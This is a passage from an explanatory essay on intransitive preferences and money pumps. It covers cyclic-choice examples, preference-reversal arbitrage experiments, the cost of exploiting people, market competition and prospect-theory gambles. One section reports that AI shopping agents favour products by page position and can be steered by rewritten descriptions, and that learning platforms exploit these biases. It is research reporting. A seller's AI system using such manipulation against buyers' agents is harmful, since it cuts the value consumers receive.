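Some cyclic choices aren't mistakes. In one of Butler and Pogrebna's examples, a fund manager will receive a reward if the portfolio she picks does better than the one she turns down. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million. B always yields $3 million. C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A beats B with probability 2/3, as does B against C, and C beats A with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. So the manager should pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

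The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in 2007 that natural selection can favour intransitive choices in animals looking for food. The options an animal has today may still be there tomorrow, so the best choice now can depend on what it could fall back on later. An invented example shows how this works. A bird has to survive two days and can feed in one place each day:

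| Place | Finds food | Goes hungry | Killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Riverbank | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Meadow | 70% | 6% | 24% |

The bird can survive one hungry day but not two in a row. If it eats on the first day, it can spend the second in the place with fewer predators. If it goes hungry, it has to spend the second day where it is most likely to find food.

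Suppose the hedge and the meadow are available on both days. If the bird starts in the hedge, it has a 20% chance of eating and can then stay there safely. Otherwise it goes to the meadow, where it has a 70% chance of finding food. Its chance of surviving is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 76%. If it starts in the meadow, its chance is 0.7 + (0.06 × 0.7) = 74.2%. It should start in the hedge. The same calculation for the other pairs gives a cycle:

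| Places available on both days | Chance of surviving, by starting place | Best start |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge and riverbank | Hedge 52.0%, riverbank 55.2% | Riverbank |
| Riverbank and meadow | Riverbank 57.8%, meadow 58.8% | Meadow |
| Meadow and hedge | Meadow 74.2%, hedge 76.0% | Hedge |

The hedge is a good place to start only when the bird can fall back on the meadow. A trader could not use a money pump on this bird, because a money pump requires the agent to give up what it trades away. If the bird had to spend both days in one place, its chances would be 57.4% in the meadow, 46.4% on the riverbank and 36% in the hedge, and it would rank them in that order, without a cycle.

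The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who would like an apple but takes nothing when only one is left in the basket, because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. These choices are incoherent by the same standard as a cycle, though they don't form one, because no ranking of "this apple" and "nothing" produces both.

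The usual reply is that we have described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and the guest can consistently rank "one of two apples" above "nothing" and "nothing" above "the last apple". The bird is choosing between plans for two days rather than between places. The fund manager is choosing between contests, and A against B is a different contest from A against C.

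I think this reply is right in all three cases, but if we allowed it every time, no one could ever violate transitivity. We could describe any choice of A over B as choosing "A when B was the alternative", so no option would appear in two different comparisons. We then couldn't use a person's past choices to predict their next one. Ngo raised the same difficulty about utility functions over whole histories of the world.

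The philosopher John Broome suggested a limit: we should treat two outcomes as different only if the difference could justify preferring one to the other. Rudeness could justify a preference, and so could a bird's fallback for tomorrow, but being offered something on a Tuesday usually couldn't. Under this limit, we have to decide which preferences are reasonable before we can say which are consistent, and many economists wanted a test of consistency that avoids such judgements. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, instead argues that some intransitive preferences are rational as they stand, because choosing is essentially comparative.

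We can measure an agent's losses by asking what it thinks of the whole sequence of choices, as with the traveller who paid for three taxi rides. The guest has no reason to regret the sequence, so by this measure the guest lost nothing.

### Random offers

Suppose an agent has real cycles in its preferences, and nobody is trying to exploit them. The agent owns one of several options. From time to time it receives an offer to swap for one of the others, chosen at random, and it pays a small fee to swap whenever it prefers the new option. Assume it is never indifferent between two options.

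If the agent prefers one option to all the others, it will stop paying once it has that option. With ten options, each offer has a one-in-nine chance of being the favourite, so the agent gets it after nine offers on average. Cycles among the other nine options can cost it a few fees before then, but it will still accept the favourite when offered it.

Lasting losses require a top cycle with at least three options. The top cycle is the smallest set of options each of which the agent prefers to everything outside the set, so once the agent holds one of them, it will never swap it for anything outside. If the set had only two options, the agent would keep the one it preferred. With three or more, the agent always prefers some other option in the set to the one it holds, so there is always an offer that will make it pay again.

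How likely is a top cycle? First suppose the agent's preferences are as disorderly as possible, with a coin flip deciding each pair. A given option beats all n − 1 others with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Two options can't both do this, so we can add the chances for all n options:

**probability of a single favourite = n / 2ⁿ⁻¹**

If an agent's preference between each pair of options is random, the probability that it prefers one option to all the others is 75% for three options, 50% for four, 31% for five and 2% for ten. With many options, such an agent will almost certainly end up in a top cycle.

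A competent agent's preferences are more orderly than that. Suppose it has a true ranking of ten options, but each pair has an independent 5% chance of being reversed. The best option still beats the other nine with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%. Occasionally a different option beats all the others, which raises the chance of having a single favourite to about 67%. So even a 5% reversal rate leaves about a one-in-three chance of a top cycle.

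That figure depends heavily on which pairs the agent gets wrong. People usually find it hardest to compare options of similar value. If only neighbours in the ranking can be reversed, still with a 5% chance each, the agent lacks a favourite only when the second option beats the first and the third beats the second. The chance of that is 0.05², or one in 400, however many options there are. But Tversky's gambles caused a much more damaging kind of inconsistency, where the comparisons between neighbours are consistent with each other but the comparison between the highest and lowest options contradicts them. If an agent ranks ten options correctly except that it prefers the worst to the best, all ten are in the top cycle. With random offers it will pay for a swap about one time in five, and will sometimes pay to exchange the best option for the worst.

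In a top cycle of three, the agent prefers only one of the other two options to the one it has. If each offer is one of those two, chosen at random, the agent pays to swap half the time. A complete round then takes six offers on average, while an exploiter who knew the cycle would need three. At $1 a swap, 100 random offers would cost the agent about $50. If the three options are the top cycle among ten, and offers come from all ten, the agent accepts only one offer in nine, and a round takes about 27 offers.

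So an agent in this model can lose a lot without an exploiter. But the model assumes that the offers never stop, that the agent can always get back what it gave up, and that its preferences stay the same.

### What breaks the loop

People consume many of the things they choose between. Someone might prefer soup to salad, salad to a sandwich and a sandwich to soup, but after eating lunch they have nothing left to swap. The next day they buy another lunch at the normal price. The cycle may lead them to a meal they'd have enjoyed slightly less than another, but it can't make them pay repeatedly for the same one.

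Other options, including most jobs and houses, disappear when the agent turns them down. Tversky pointed out that a person who has chosen y over x, and then z over y, is usually committed to z and may never compare it with x, which may no longer be available. Suppose that each job someone leaves has a one-in-ten chance of being open when they would want it back. They can complete a first round of a three-job cycle only if the original job reopens. A second round requires three more reopenings, so if all four reopenings are independent, the chance of completing both rounds is at most one in 10,000.

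An agent can still suffer a single loss this way. Tversky describes a man who plans to buy a basic car for $2,089. He adds power steering for $78, because that seems small next to the price of the car, then a radio for $47, then power brakes for $64. He keeps adding extras until the car costs $2,593. He may now prefer the basic car, because he would never have paid $504 for all the extras together. If he has signed the contract, the cycle has led him to make one bad purchase. He would become a money pump only if a dealer bought back the extras and then offered them again.

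Swapping also takes money and time, such as fees, removal vans and hours of paperwork. The agent loses these each time it goes round the cycle, but it won't swap at all unless it prefers the new option strongly enough to accept the loss. The highest and lowest expected values among Tversky's five gambles differ by only 37 cents. A student might pay a few cents to exchange one for another, but a $5 fee would probably end the trading. An agent can only lose large sums in each round if it has a strong preference at every step, and the experiments have mostly found cycles between options that are close in value.

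Finally, tastes change, so if offers come only once a year, an agent's preferences may no longer form a cycle by the time it gets all the way round. Someone who moves from the city to the country and back over twenty years pays for two moves, but they may have wanted quiet while their children were small and theatres afterwards. The case for calling the round trip a waste is therefore weaker when offers come more slowly.

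These obstacles may help explain why money pumps are so hard to find. *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, reviewed 107 articles and found no demonstration of a person being continually exploited through intransitive choices, although small accidental losses would be easy to miss. Tversky thought that rules of thumb like his employer's might serve people well in general, because the world, unlike his experiments, isn't usually designed to take advantage of them. The obstacles are weakest for things that last, can be swapped cheaply and are offered repeatedly, such as phone contracts, subscriptions and financial assets.

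## What happened when experimenters exploited people's inconsistent choices?

The sequence of swaps needed to exploit someone's inconsistent choices rarely occurs in ordinary life, but an experimenter can arrange it. Very few researchers have done so and measured how much participants lost.

### Searching for evidence of a cost

None of the 107 articles that Arkes and colleagues found showed a person becoming a money pump. They searched for the terms "money pump" and "Dutch book" paired with words for transitivity, and read the full text only when the title or abstract suggested that the researchers had tested for exploitation.

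They also searched for work on preference reversals, which happen when someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. They found 1,036 articles, of which only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost anything by it. Another 200 publications dealt with people whose preference between two options changes when a third becomes available, and none showed that this led to a loss. Hundreds more studied framing, where people choose differently when an experimenter describes the same options in different words. Among these, a group of negotiation experiments came closest to showing a loss. Some took place in business classes where the number of deals a student reached could affect their grade.

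In October 2011, one of the three researchers asked a mailing list of about 1,000 decision researchers for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. Respondents proposed ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look. In that study, from 2004, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson found that people placed hypothetical bets as though two events together were more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with real payoffs in 1983. Neither team tested whether people would keep making the mistake once someone exploited it.

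Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to need testing, or they may have looked for costs, found none and been unable to publish. In the largest search, the 1,032 articles that didn't test for a cost are no evidence either way, so the case rests mainly on the four that did.

### How to profit from a preference reversal

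The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary gambles such as these:

- **The safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **The long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two gambles have almost the same expected value, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble if they owned it. Across six pairs like this one, they chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot 42.5% of the time. They chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer bet only 3% of the time, so carelessness alone can't explain the pattern.

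Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a gamble and to choose between two. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards for the chance of losing. The safer bet needs hardly any adjustment, but the long shot needs a large one, and people don't adjust enough. When they choose between two gambles, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the probabilities.

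On average, the students priced the safer bets 7 cents below their expected value and the long shots $3.56 above it. Someone who priced the example in the same way would ask $3.88 for the safer bet and $7.50 for the long shot. If this person would still rather play the safer bet, an arbitrager (a trader who makes a riskless profit from inconsistent prices) can exploit them in three steps:

1. Sell them the long shot for $7.50.
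2. Offer them the safer bet in exchange for it, which they accept because they prefer it.
3. Buy the safer bet from them for $3.88.

The arbitrager now owns both gambles again and has gained $3.62, although nobody has played either one. The sequence can then start again.

The first step is weak because the person said they would sell the long shot for $7.50, but the arbitrager needs them to buy it at that price. People usually ask more for a gamble than they would pay for it. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked other students for buying prices, using a larger set of gambles, the average price of the long shots was 4 cents below their expected value. An arbitrager limited to offers that people would freely accept would therefore earn much less than $3.62.

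In a third experiment, 14 students played the gambles for real money after careful instruction. The experimenter interviewed 11 who had reversed their preferences and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when the experimenter explained how the three trades would drain their winnings, and two refused to change anything. One student used separate methods for pricing and choosing, and said that "in terms of just betting, they're sound enough".

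Economists were suspicious of these results. Grether and Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit them, but still saw reversals when people played for real money. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz later reexamined the existing data in *Preference Reversals* and found that when people earned most by stating their true values, stable preferences plus random errors could explain the answers as well as any model could. If so, an arbitrager can profit from a mistake someone has already made but can't count on that person to repeat it.

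### Four experiments with arbitrage

The earliest of the four experiments had the weakest effect. In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) used arbitrage against people who reversed their preferences. According to Arkes and colleagues, this cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals less frequent, though they were already uncommon. The cost of a reversal is the gap between the two prices, so people had apparently moved their prices closer together without putting them in the right order.

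Chu and Chu (1990) made participants carry out the losing trades that their inconsistent prices and choices implied. The groups that faced at most two such trades made 39 preference reversals in total before trading and five afterwards. In a group with no limit on trades, the number of reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades. People who had lost money this way also avoided reversals with new pairs of gambles.

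Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether consistency learned through arbitrage carries over to other choices. At first, participants reversed their preferences 33% of the time. The rate halved after three rounds of arbitrage and fell below 5% after the ninth. Participants also became more consistent about hypothetical gambles where nobody exploited their reversals, including gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did this mainly by lowering the prices they put on long shots.

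In the fourth experiment, by Cherry and Shogren (2007), only two of 54 participants were still reversing their preferences after three rounds of arbitrage. Reversals also fell in a version where the experimenters explained money pumps with made-up examples and took no one's money. As in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews, many people changed their answers without losing anything.

The figures from Cherry and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much learning reduces the loss. Suppose each round offers one chance to exploit a person. Someone who reversed their preferences 33% of the time and never learned would lose money about three times in nine rounds. If the rate fell steadily between the reported figures, the average participant would lose money about one and a half times over the same nine rounds, and less than once in every 20 rounds after that.

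Chu and Chu's participants couldn't refuse the trades, so the chance of completing the full round, in the identity from the first section, was fixed at 100%. They might have lost less if they could have refused. The experiment shows how quickly people revise their stated preferences when they have to act on them. All four experiments dealt with preference reversals, which a person can repair by changing one price. Repairing a cycle among three options requires changing a choice, which may be harder.

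### Repeated markets without an arbitrager

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that these experiments are a good guide to everyday markets. Losing money within minutes of a mistake is bound to make people more careful. But they argue that outside the laboratory, such transparent money pumps usually occur only in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves from those with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, rather than by making their preferences consistent. So they asked whether ordinary trading also makes people more consistent.

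Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price gambles in a repeated auction, where the person who asked the lowest price sold their gamble at the second-lowest asking price. The usual preference reversals appeared in the first round. After five rounds, people's prices mostly agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals no longer ran mostly in one direction.

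Loomes and colleagues suspected that people had simply copied the market price. In this kind of auction, the price always comes from the low end of what people ask. Someone unsure what a gamble is worth may move their asking price towards the market price, and asking prices for long shots have more room to drop. Reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had learned anything about their own preferences. Cox and Grether's data did show that people's asking prices followed earlier market prices.

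To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues set the market price at the median of what people asked or bid. They ran six rounds of each auction with 175 students, in groups of five or seven. The safer bet was an 81% chance of £4, and the long shot was a 19% chance of £18. At the end, each student chose between the two. The table shows how many students set prices that contradicted their choice.

| | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
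|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling prices, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying prices, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying prices, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 with selling prices and from 49 to 53 with buying prices. But the same auctions reduced another inconsistency. In the first round, students asked £1.46 more to sell the long shot than they would pay to buy it, and by the sixth round they asked only 53p more.

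Loomes and colleagues suggest that auctions lead people to correct only the mistakes that leave them worse off. Someone who asks too much to try to bargain will miss a good sale, notice, and ask for less next time. But someone who overvalues a long shot because they start from the size of the prize gets no sign that their valuation is wrong. Even a mistaken bid costs the bidder nothing if a correct bid would have led to the same trade.

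The averages from this experiment also give a more realistic estimate of what an arbitrager could earn. In the first round, students would on average pay £3.93 for the long shot and accept £3.49 for the safer bet. An arbitrager who traded at those prices with someone who preferred the safer bet would gain 44p a round. By the sixth round the gain would be 46p, or about 13% of the long shot's expected value. These estimates are rough, because the averages include students who preferred the long shot and would have refused the swap. Still, there is no sign in them that experience of the market would have protected anyone.

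Experience can even replace one inconsistency with another. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, found that a limited amount of trading eliminated the usual reversal, but further trading encouraged its mirror image, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer bet. An arbitrager can exploit that too by making the same trades in the opposite direction. Participants tended to lower their bids after a bad result. This may explain the mirror image, since a long shot usually loses, so people would lower their bids for it more often.

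Seeing how gambles turn out seems to affect people's choices even when no money is at stake. In *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, stable preferences and random errors could not explain the answers of people who only imagined the gambles. When the experimenters played the gambles out without paying anyone, that explanation again fit the answers. The researchers suggest that seeing the outcomes let people keep score.

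### Why do we never hear of people who have been money-pumped?

The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) argues that a non-transitive ranking may be the best available way to handle some long shots. He considers two reasons why money pumps might not harm people in practice. One is that nobody offers people the trades that would exploit them. The other, which he finds more plausible, is that people don't follow their preferences as rigidly as the argument assumes. When they see that their preferences are about to make them a money pump, they change them or stop acting on some of them. He concludes that money pumps are no practical danger to humans, even if being vulnerable to them is a failure of perfect rationality.

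The arbitrage experiments support the idea that people are flexible. Most participants stopped reversing their preferences within a few rounds, and some needed only an explanation. But they had to notice the problem first, and many started with prices an arbitrager could exploit. Beckstead's first answer may therefore matter more than he allows. If people rarely encounter such trades, they have little chance to learn from them, and a scheme that hid the connection between its steps might exploit them repeatedly.

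The experiments made it unusually easy for participants to connect their losses to their inconsistent choices, because the losses came within minutes and had few other explanations. A household that overpays slightly on one contract in March and gives up something valuable on another in October may never connect the two. Fast learning in the laboratory is good evidence that people learn to avoid obvious, repeated losses, but the results from ordinary auctions give less reason to expect the same of small losses spread over time.

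Learning also limits an arbitrager's gains less when the arbitrager approaches many people than when they approach one person repeatedly. If Cherry and colleagues' figures held elsewhere, an arbitrager would find about 330 reversals by approaching 1,000 inexperienced people once each, but about 50 at most by approaching one person 1,000 times.

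## When is an incoherent agent worth exploiting?

An arbitrager who keeps looking for new people to exploit has to pay to find and reach them. Exploitation pays only if

**rounds completed × fee per round > cost of finding the inconsistency + cost of reaching the agent + cost of carrying out the trades + expected loss from stopping midway**

The last cost arises because the exploiter has to own whatever the agent wants next. If the agent refuses to keep trading, the exploiter may be stuck with goods that are hard to sell.

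An exploiter with high costs can't always cover them by raising the fee. An agent that would pay at most $5 to swap A for C will refuse to pay $6, so the fee for a full round can't exceed the total the agent would pay across all the steps. In *Money pumping*, an essay defending expected utility, the exploiter charges only a tiny amount, which is enough to show that someone is exploitable but may not cover an exploiter's costs.

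### A cycle that isn't worth exploiting

Suppose Anna owns guitar A. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay up to $5 for each swap. A dealer who stocks B and C charges her $4 a swap. She has a 90% chance of accepting each offer, and trading ends the first time she refuses. On average she accepts nine swaps, enough for three full rounds.

The dealer doesn't know that Anna's preferences are cyclical. He has to ask his customers to compare the guitars, which costs him $2 of his time per customer, and only one customer in 50 gives cyclical answers. Finding a customer like Anna therefore costs him $100 on average. He can return B and C to his stock, but A is an unpopular model, and there is a 63% chance that the trading will stop while he has it, which would lose him $20.

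| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees from nine swaps at $4 | $36.00 |
| Finding a customer with a cycle | −$100.00 |
| Contacting her and arranging to meet | −$10.00 |
| Carrying out nine swaps at $1 | −$9.00 |
| Expected loss on guitar A | −$12.60 |
| **Result** | **−$95.60** |

Anna's preferences are cyclic, and she would trade around the cycle several times, but the dealer loses money by looking for it. Raising the fee to $5 would bring in only another $9.

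Before paying for the search, the dealer would make $4.40 from Anna. If a program could identify customers like her from their past purchases for $1 each, he would earn $3.40 from each of them. If 1,000 customers let the same software choose for them, and that software had the same preference cycle as Anna, he would pay the $100 for the search only once. He would break even at the 23rd customer and make about $4,300 in total.

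### Automated search and identical buyers

Getting the data on a shopper's purchases is likely to be harder for an exploiter than searching it. The 26 baskets that Echenique and colleagues had for each household can form more than 10²⁵ cycles, but standard algorithms can find the cycle with the highest profit per dollar of spending without checking them all. According to *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), calculating the average index over all the cycles that violate GARP is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large data set. But an exploiter doesn't need the average. In that paper's example, a shopper's three baskets contain three such cycles, worth $5, $3 and $7, and the exploiter can choose the best one.

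AI shopping agents, programs that compare products and buy or recommend one, could give an exploiter many identical buyers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the models it tested were more likely to choose a product in some positions on the page than in others. Such an agent can choose a different product when a shop rearranges the same ones, so no single ranking of the products explains its choices. The researchers also had a program rewrite product descriptions using competitors' sales data. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in 25% of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

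Sellers may be able to exploit such weaknesses without deliberately looking for them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a market with six sellers, a platform that ranks their products, and a shopping agent with biases like those measured in real models. The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error which actions raised their profits, without being told about the agent's biases. Consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, was 37.1% lower than in a market where the platform ranked products by quality and the sellers didn't manipulate their descriptions.

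The platform caused most of the harm to consumers. Consumer surplus fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, because sellers of better products had higher profit margins and could spend more on their descriptions.

Affonso's shopping agent was a formula whose biases stayed the same for 20,000 rounds, but real agents' biases change. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. A seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost the advantage with every user of that model at once.

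### How competition removes the profit

Competition between dealers can also make exploitation unprofitable. If a second dealer learned of Anna's cycle, he could offer her the same swaps for $3. The first dealer could then offer them for $2, and the fee would fall towards the $1 that each swap costs a dealer. At that price, neither could recover the cost of finding her.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a result of this kind for people whose tastes change over time. Someone might plan today to save tomorrow, then spend the money when tomorrow comes. No single utility function fits both the plan and the later choice, so a trader might profit by dealing with the person both before and after the change.

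Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example. A consumer has three units of food for today, two for tomorrow and one for the day after. Each day she gives the present twice as much weight as any later day:

- **Today:** U = ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)
- **Tomorrow:** U = ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats on days 1, 2 and 3. Today she wants to eat equal amounts on days 2 and 3, and she wrongly expects to want the same tomorrow. A trader can therefore sell her a more even plan today and a less even one tomorrow.

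| Food on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A trader without rivals makes each offer just good enough for her to accept and keeps the difference. She ends up with less food on all three days, and the trader gains about a third of a unit, or 5.6% of what she began with. When traders compete, any who tried to keep that much would lose her to a rival with a better offer. They end up exchanging food one for one, and her second trade only reverses the first.

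Competition doesn't protect an agent whose mistake only one seller can exploit. Laibson imagines someone who would pay $10 million for an apple because they think it will save their life. If many farms sell apples, they can buy one at the ordinary price. But if they believe that only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows it, they may have to pay the $10 million.

### The conditions for the theorem

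Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out the theorem's assumptions for an economy with three periods. Everyone knows the present and future prices, which don't change between periods. In each period, a person's utility is the sum of separate terms, one for each period's consumption (time separability). More consumption is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. People can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, including mistaken ones. Under these conditions, a competitive equilibrium exists in which nobody makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with.

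Fixed prices do much to protect an incoherent agent from exploitation. If someone can only exchange goods for others with the same total price, they can't lose wealth by trading, however often they change their mind. They could still lose it by leaving some of it unspent. Time-separable preferences rule this out because having more to spend tomorrow would lead the person to consume more in every remaining period, so they have no reason to throw anything away today.

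Laibson and Yariv show what can go wrong without time separability. They describe a consumer who today cares only about c₃, but whose utility tomorrow will be

U = ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose α = 0.5, prices are equal, and she eats nothing on the first day. If she has 0.9 units left for the last two days, she will eat 0.8 tomorrow and leave 0.1, but if she has only 0.5, she will save all of it. Today she would therefore give away 0.4 units to stop herself from eating tomorrow. Someone who collected those units would profit, even though she foresees exactly what she will do.

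An incoherent agent can also lose through transaction costs. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people have mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. In the competitive example above, suppose each trade costs 0.05 units of food. The consumer pays to even out her plan today, pays again to undo the change tomorrow, and finishes with 2.95, 1.95 and 1. She would not have made the first trade if she had known she would reverse it. Whoever collects the transaction costs gains what she loses, and need not know anything about her preferences.

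The theorem doesn't directly cover a cycle like Anna's, because someone with time-separable preferences has a consistent ranking within each period. The argument about rival dealers suggests that competition would lower her fees too, but she would still pay the dealers' costs each time she went round the cycle.

### Losses that aren't Dutch books

Even when the theorem holds, trading can leave a person worse off by their own standards. Laibson starts the same consumer with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for the three days. In a competitive market, she trades first to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then to 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units in total, so nobody has taken any food from her. But the final plan is worse than the original by her preferences on the first day. It is also worse by her preferences on the second and third days, since she has half a unit less to eat on the third day.

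Credit contracts can do similar harm. In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka model borrowers who overestimate their future self-control. Lenders offer a loan that seems cheap if repaid early, with an expensive option to delay. Borrowers plan to repay early but delay when the time comes. Competition drives the lenders' profits to zero, but borrowers still repay later than planned and, under mild conditions, borrow too much. In their model, even a tiny overestimate of self-control is enough to cause this.

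Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, find that when consumers give extra weight to the present and don't expect to keep doing so, their loss from this bias shrinks towards zero as contracts get longer, even if the firm has all the bargaining power. But the loss doesn't vanish if firms don't know how strong the bias is, or if they can't stop consumers from also making contracts with other firms.

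Heidhues and colleagues also explain how firms can keep a profit in a market that looks competitive. Suppose each ordinary customer of a bank will pay $200 in fees they didn't expect. Competition should push banks to return that money through welcome bonuses of up to $200. But people with no interest in the account could then sign up, take the bonus and avoid the fees. If enough people would do this, banks can offer only small bonuses, and they keep the rest of the $200.

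Competition also lowers prices slowly when buyers misjudge what they are buying. In one model Laibson presents, buyers' errors about the value of each product follow a bell curve. Increasing the number of competing firms from ten to a million reduces the amount they charge above cost only to 32% of its earlier level. Each firm still attracts some customers who overestimate its product, and it has little reason to correct them.

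### Buyers who trust one success story

Laibson and Yariv's consumers know the prices, though they may misjudge themselves. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study buyers who misjudge what they are buying. Each buyer considering a lottery looks at one person who has already bought it, and buys it if that person had a good experience.

Suppose a trader sells $10 tickets, each with a 50% chance of paying $11, to people who follow this rule. A ticket is worth $5.50 on average, but a winner gains $1. If 1,000 people each ask one earlier buyer, about 500 will hear of a win and buy a ticket. They pay $5,000 and win back about $2,750, leaving the trader with about $2,250. About half of these new buyers win, and each person asks only one buyer, so about half of the next 1,000 people will also hear of a win and buy, despite the earlier losses.

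Rubinstein and Spiegler show that this kind of exploitation can happen in an ordinary-looking market through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Buyers can gain from such an asset only by reselling it at a profit, so the gains that attract new buyers come from other buyers, and the exploiter doesn't have to pay for any prizes.

The difference comes from what buyers are assumed to know. If they understood the asset's future prices, as Laibson and Yariv's consumers do, one person's success would not lead them to buy it. Competition among sellers can't protect buyers who value the asset wrongly at any price above zero.

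Elm Wealth's *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026) describes a related mistake. An investor expects a share to keep rising at the rate it rose over the past year. Two traders sell him shares when his forecast rises and buy them back when it falls. When the price is $100, up 25% from $80 a year earlier, he keeps half his wealth in the share. When the price falls to $95, the past year's return drops to 18.75%, and he cuts his holding to 37.5% of his wealth. If he started with $200, he sells 0.23 of a share at $95. If the price then returns to $100, he buys almost all of it back, and the round trip costs him $1.15, just under 0.6% of his wealth.

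The traders can repeat this only if they can move the price. In a market with many participants, others would buy at $95 if they thought the share was worth $100, which would push the price back up before the investor sold much.

### Gambles with no limit on the profit

The largest theoretical profits come from selling gambles. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) describes people who judge outcomes as gains or losses, mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, proved that a firm can make its expected profit as large as it likes by designing gambles that such people accept. Their conditions hold for almost every version of the theory that economists use.

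The following formula is a common way of turning a true probability p into the weight a person gives it:

**w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)**

With γ = 0.65, a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of about 0.000126, or 126 times its actual probability. Suppose a buyer uses these weights, minds losses twice as much as gains, and otherwise values money in proportion to its amount. A firm offers a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1.6 million, with a loss of $100 the rest of the time. The buyer values the prize at about $201 and counts the loss as just under $200, so the buyer accepts. The prize costs the firm $1.60 on average, which leaves an expected profit of $98.40. If the firm multiplies the prize and the loss by ten, the buyer still accepts and the expected profit rises to $984.

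Competition doesn't stop this in the model. Azevedo and Gottlieb show that for any gamble, there is another that both the firm and the buyer prefer. Firms can therefore keep replacing one another's gambles with more extreme ones, and the market never reaches an equilibrium. Laibson and Yariv's theorem describes what happens in an equilibrium, and its assumptions guarantee that one exists. It covers people who choose between known amounts of consumption and value each extra unit less. Azevedo and Gottlieb's model has no equilibrium because buyers overweight small probabilities and firms can offer gambles of any size.

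In practice, buyers can't lose more than they have, and firms can't promise prizes they could never pay. Few people would stake their savings on a one-in-a-million chance, whatever the prize. The unlimited profit may therefore be a flaw in the formulas, which psychologists developed to explain much smaller gambles. But buyers with limited wealth can still lose a lot. Liu, Miller and Psomas find in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer* that a seller can make extreme lotteries attractive even to a buyer who is only mildly optimistic.

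The firm's profit also depends on whether it can pay the buyer. *Gacha Game* (Gan, 2022) studies sellers who can only take money, such as video game makers who sell loot boxes, which have a chance of containing an item the player wants. The most profitable scheme against a player who doesn't foresee her own behaviour is a box with the same chance of success every time. With the weights above, a 1% chance feels like 4.7%, so a player who values an item at $100 would pay $4.60 for a box. Each time, she thinks she will buy just one more, but on average she needs 100 boxes to get the item and pays $460.

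A player who foresees that she will keep buying also gives too much weight to the small chance of a huge total bill. The seller does best by insuring her against that bill, letting her buy the item outright for what it is worth to her after a certain number of failures. With the same weights, and money counted at face value, the seller can't make more than about $125 on average from an item worth $100 to the player. Gan warns that this limit disappears if players can resell what they win, because the seller can then offer items that are as good as cash.

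## Where do businesses and traders profit from inconsistent choices?

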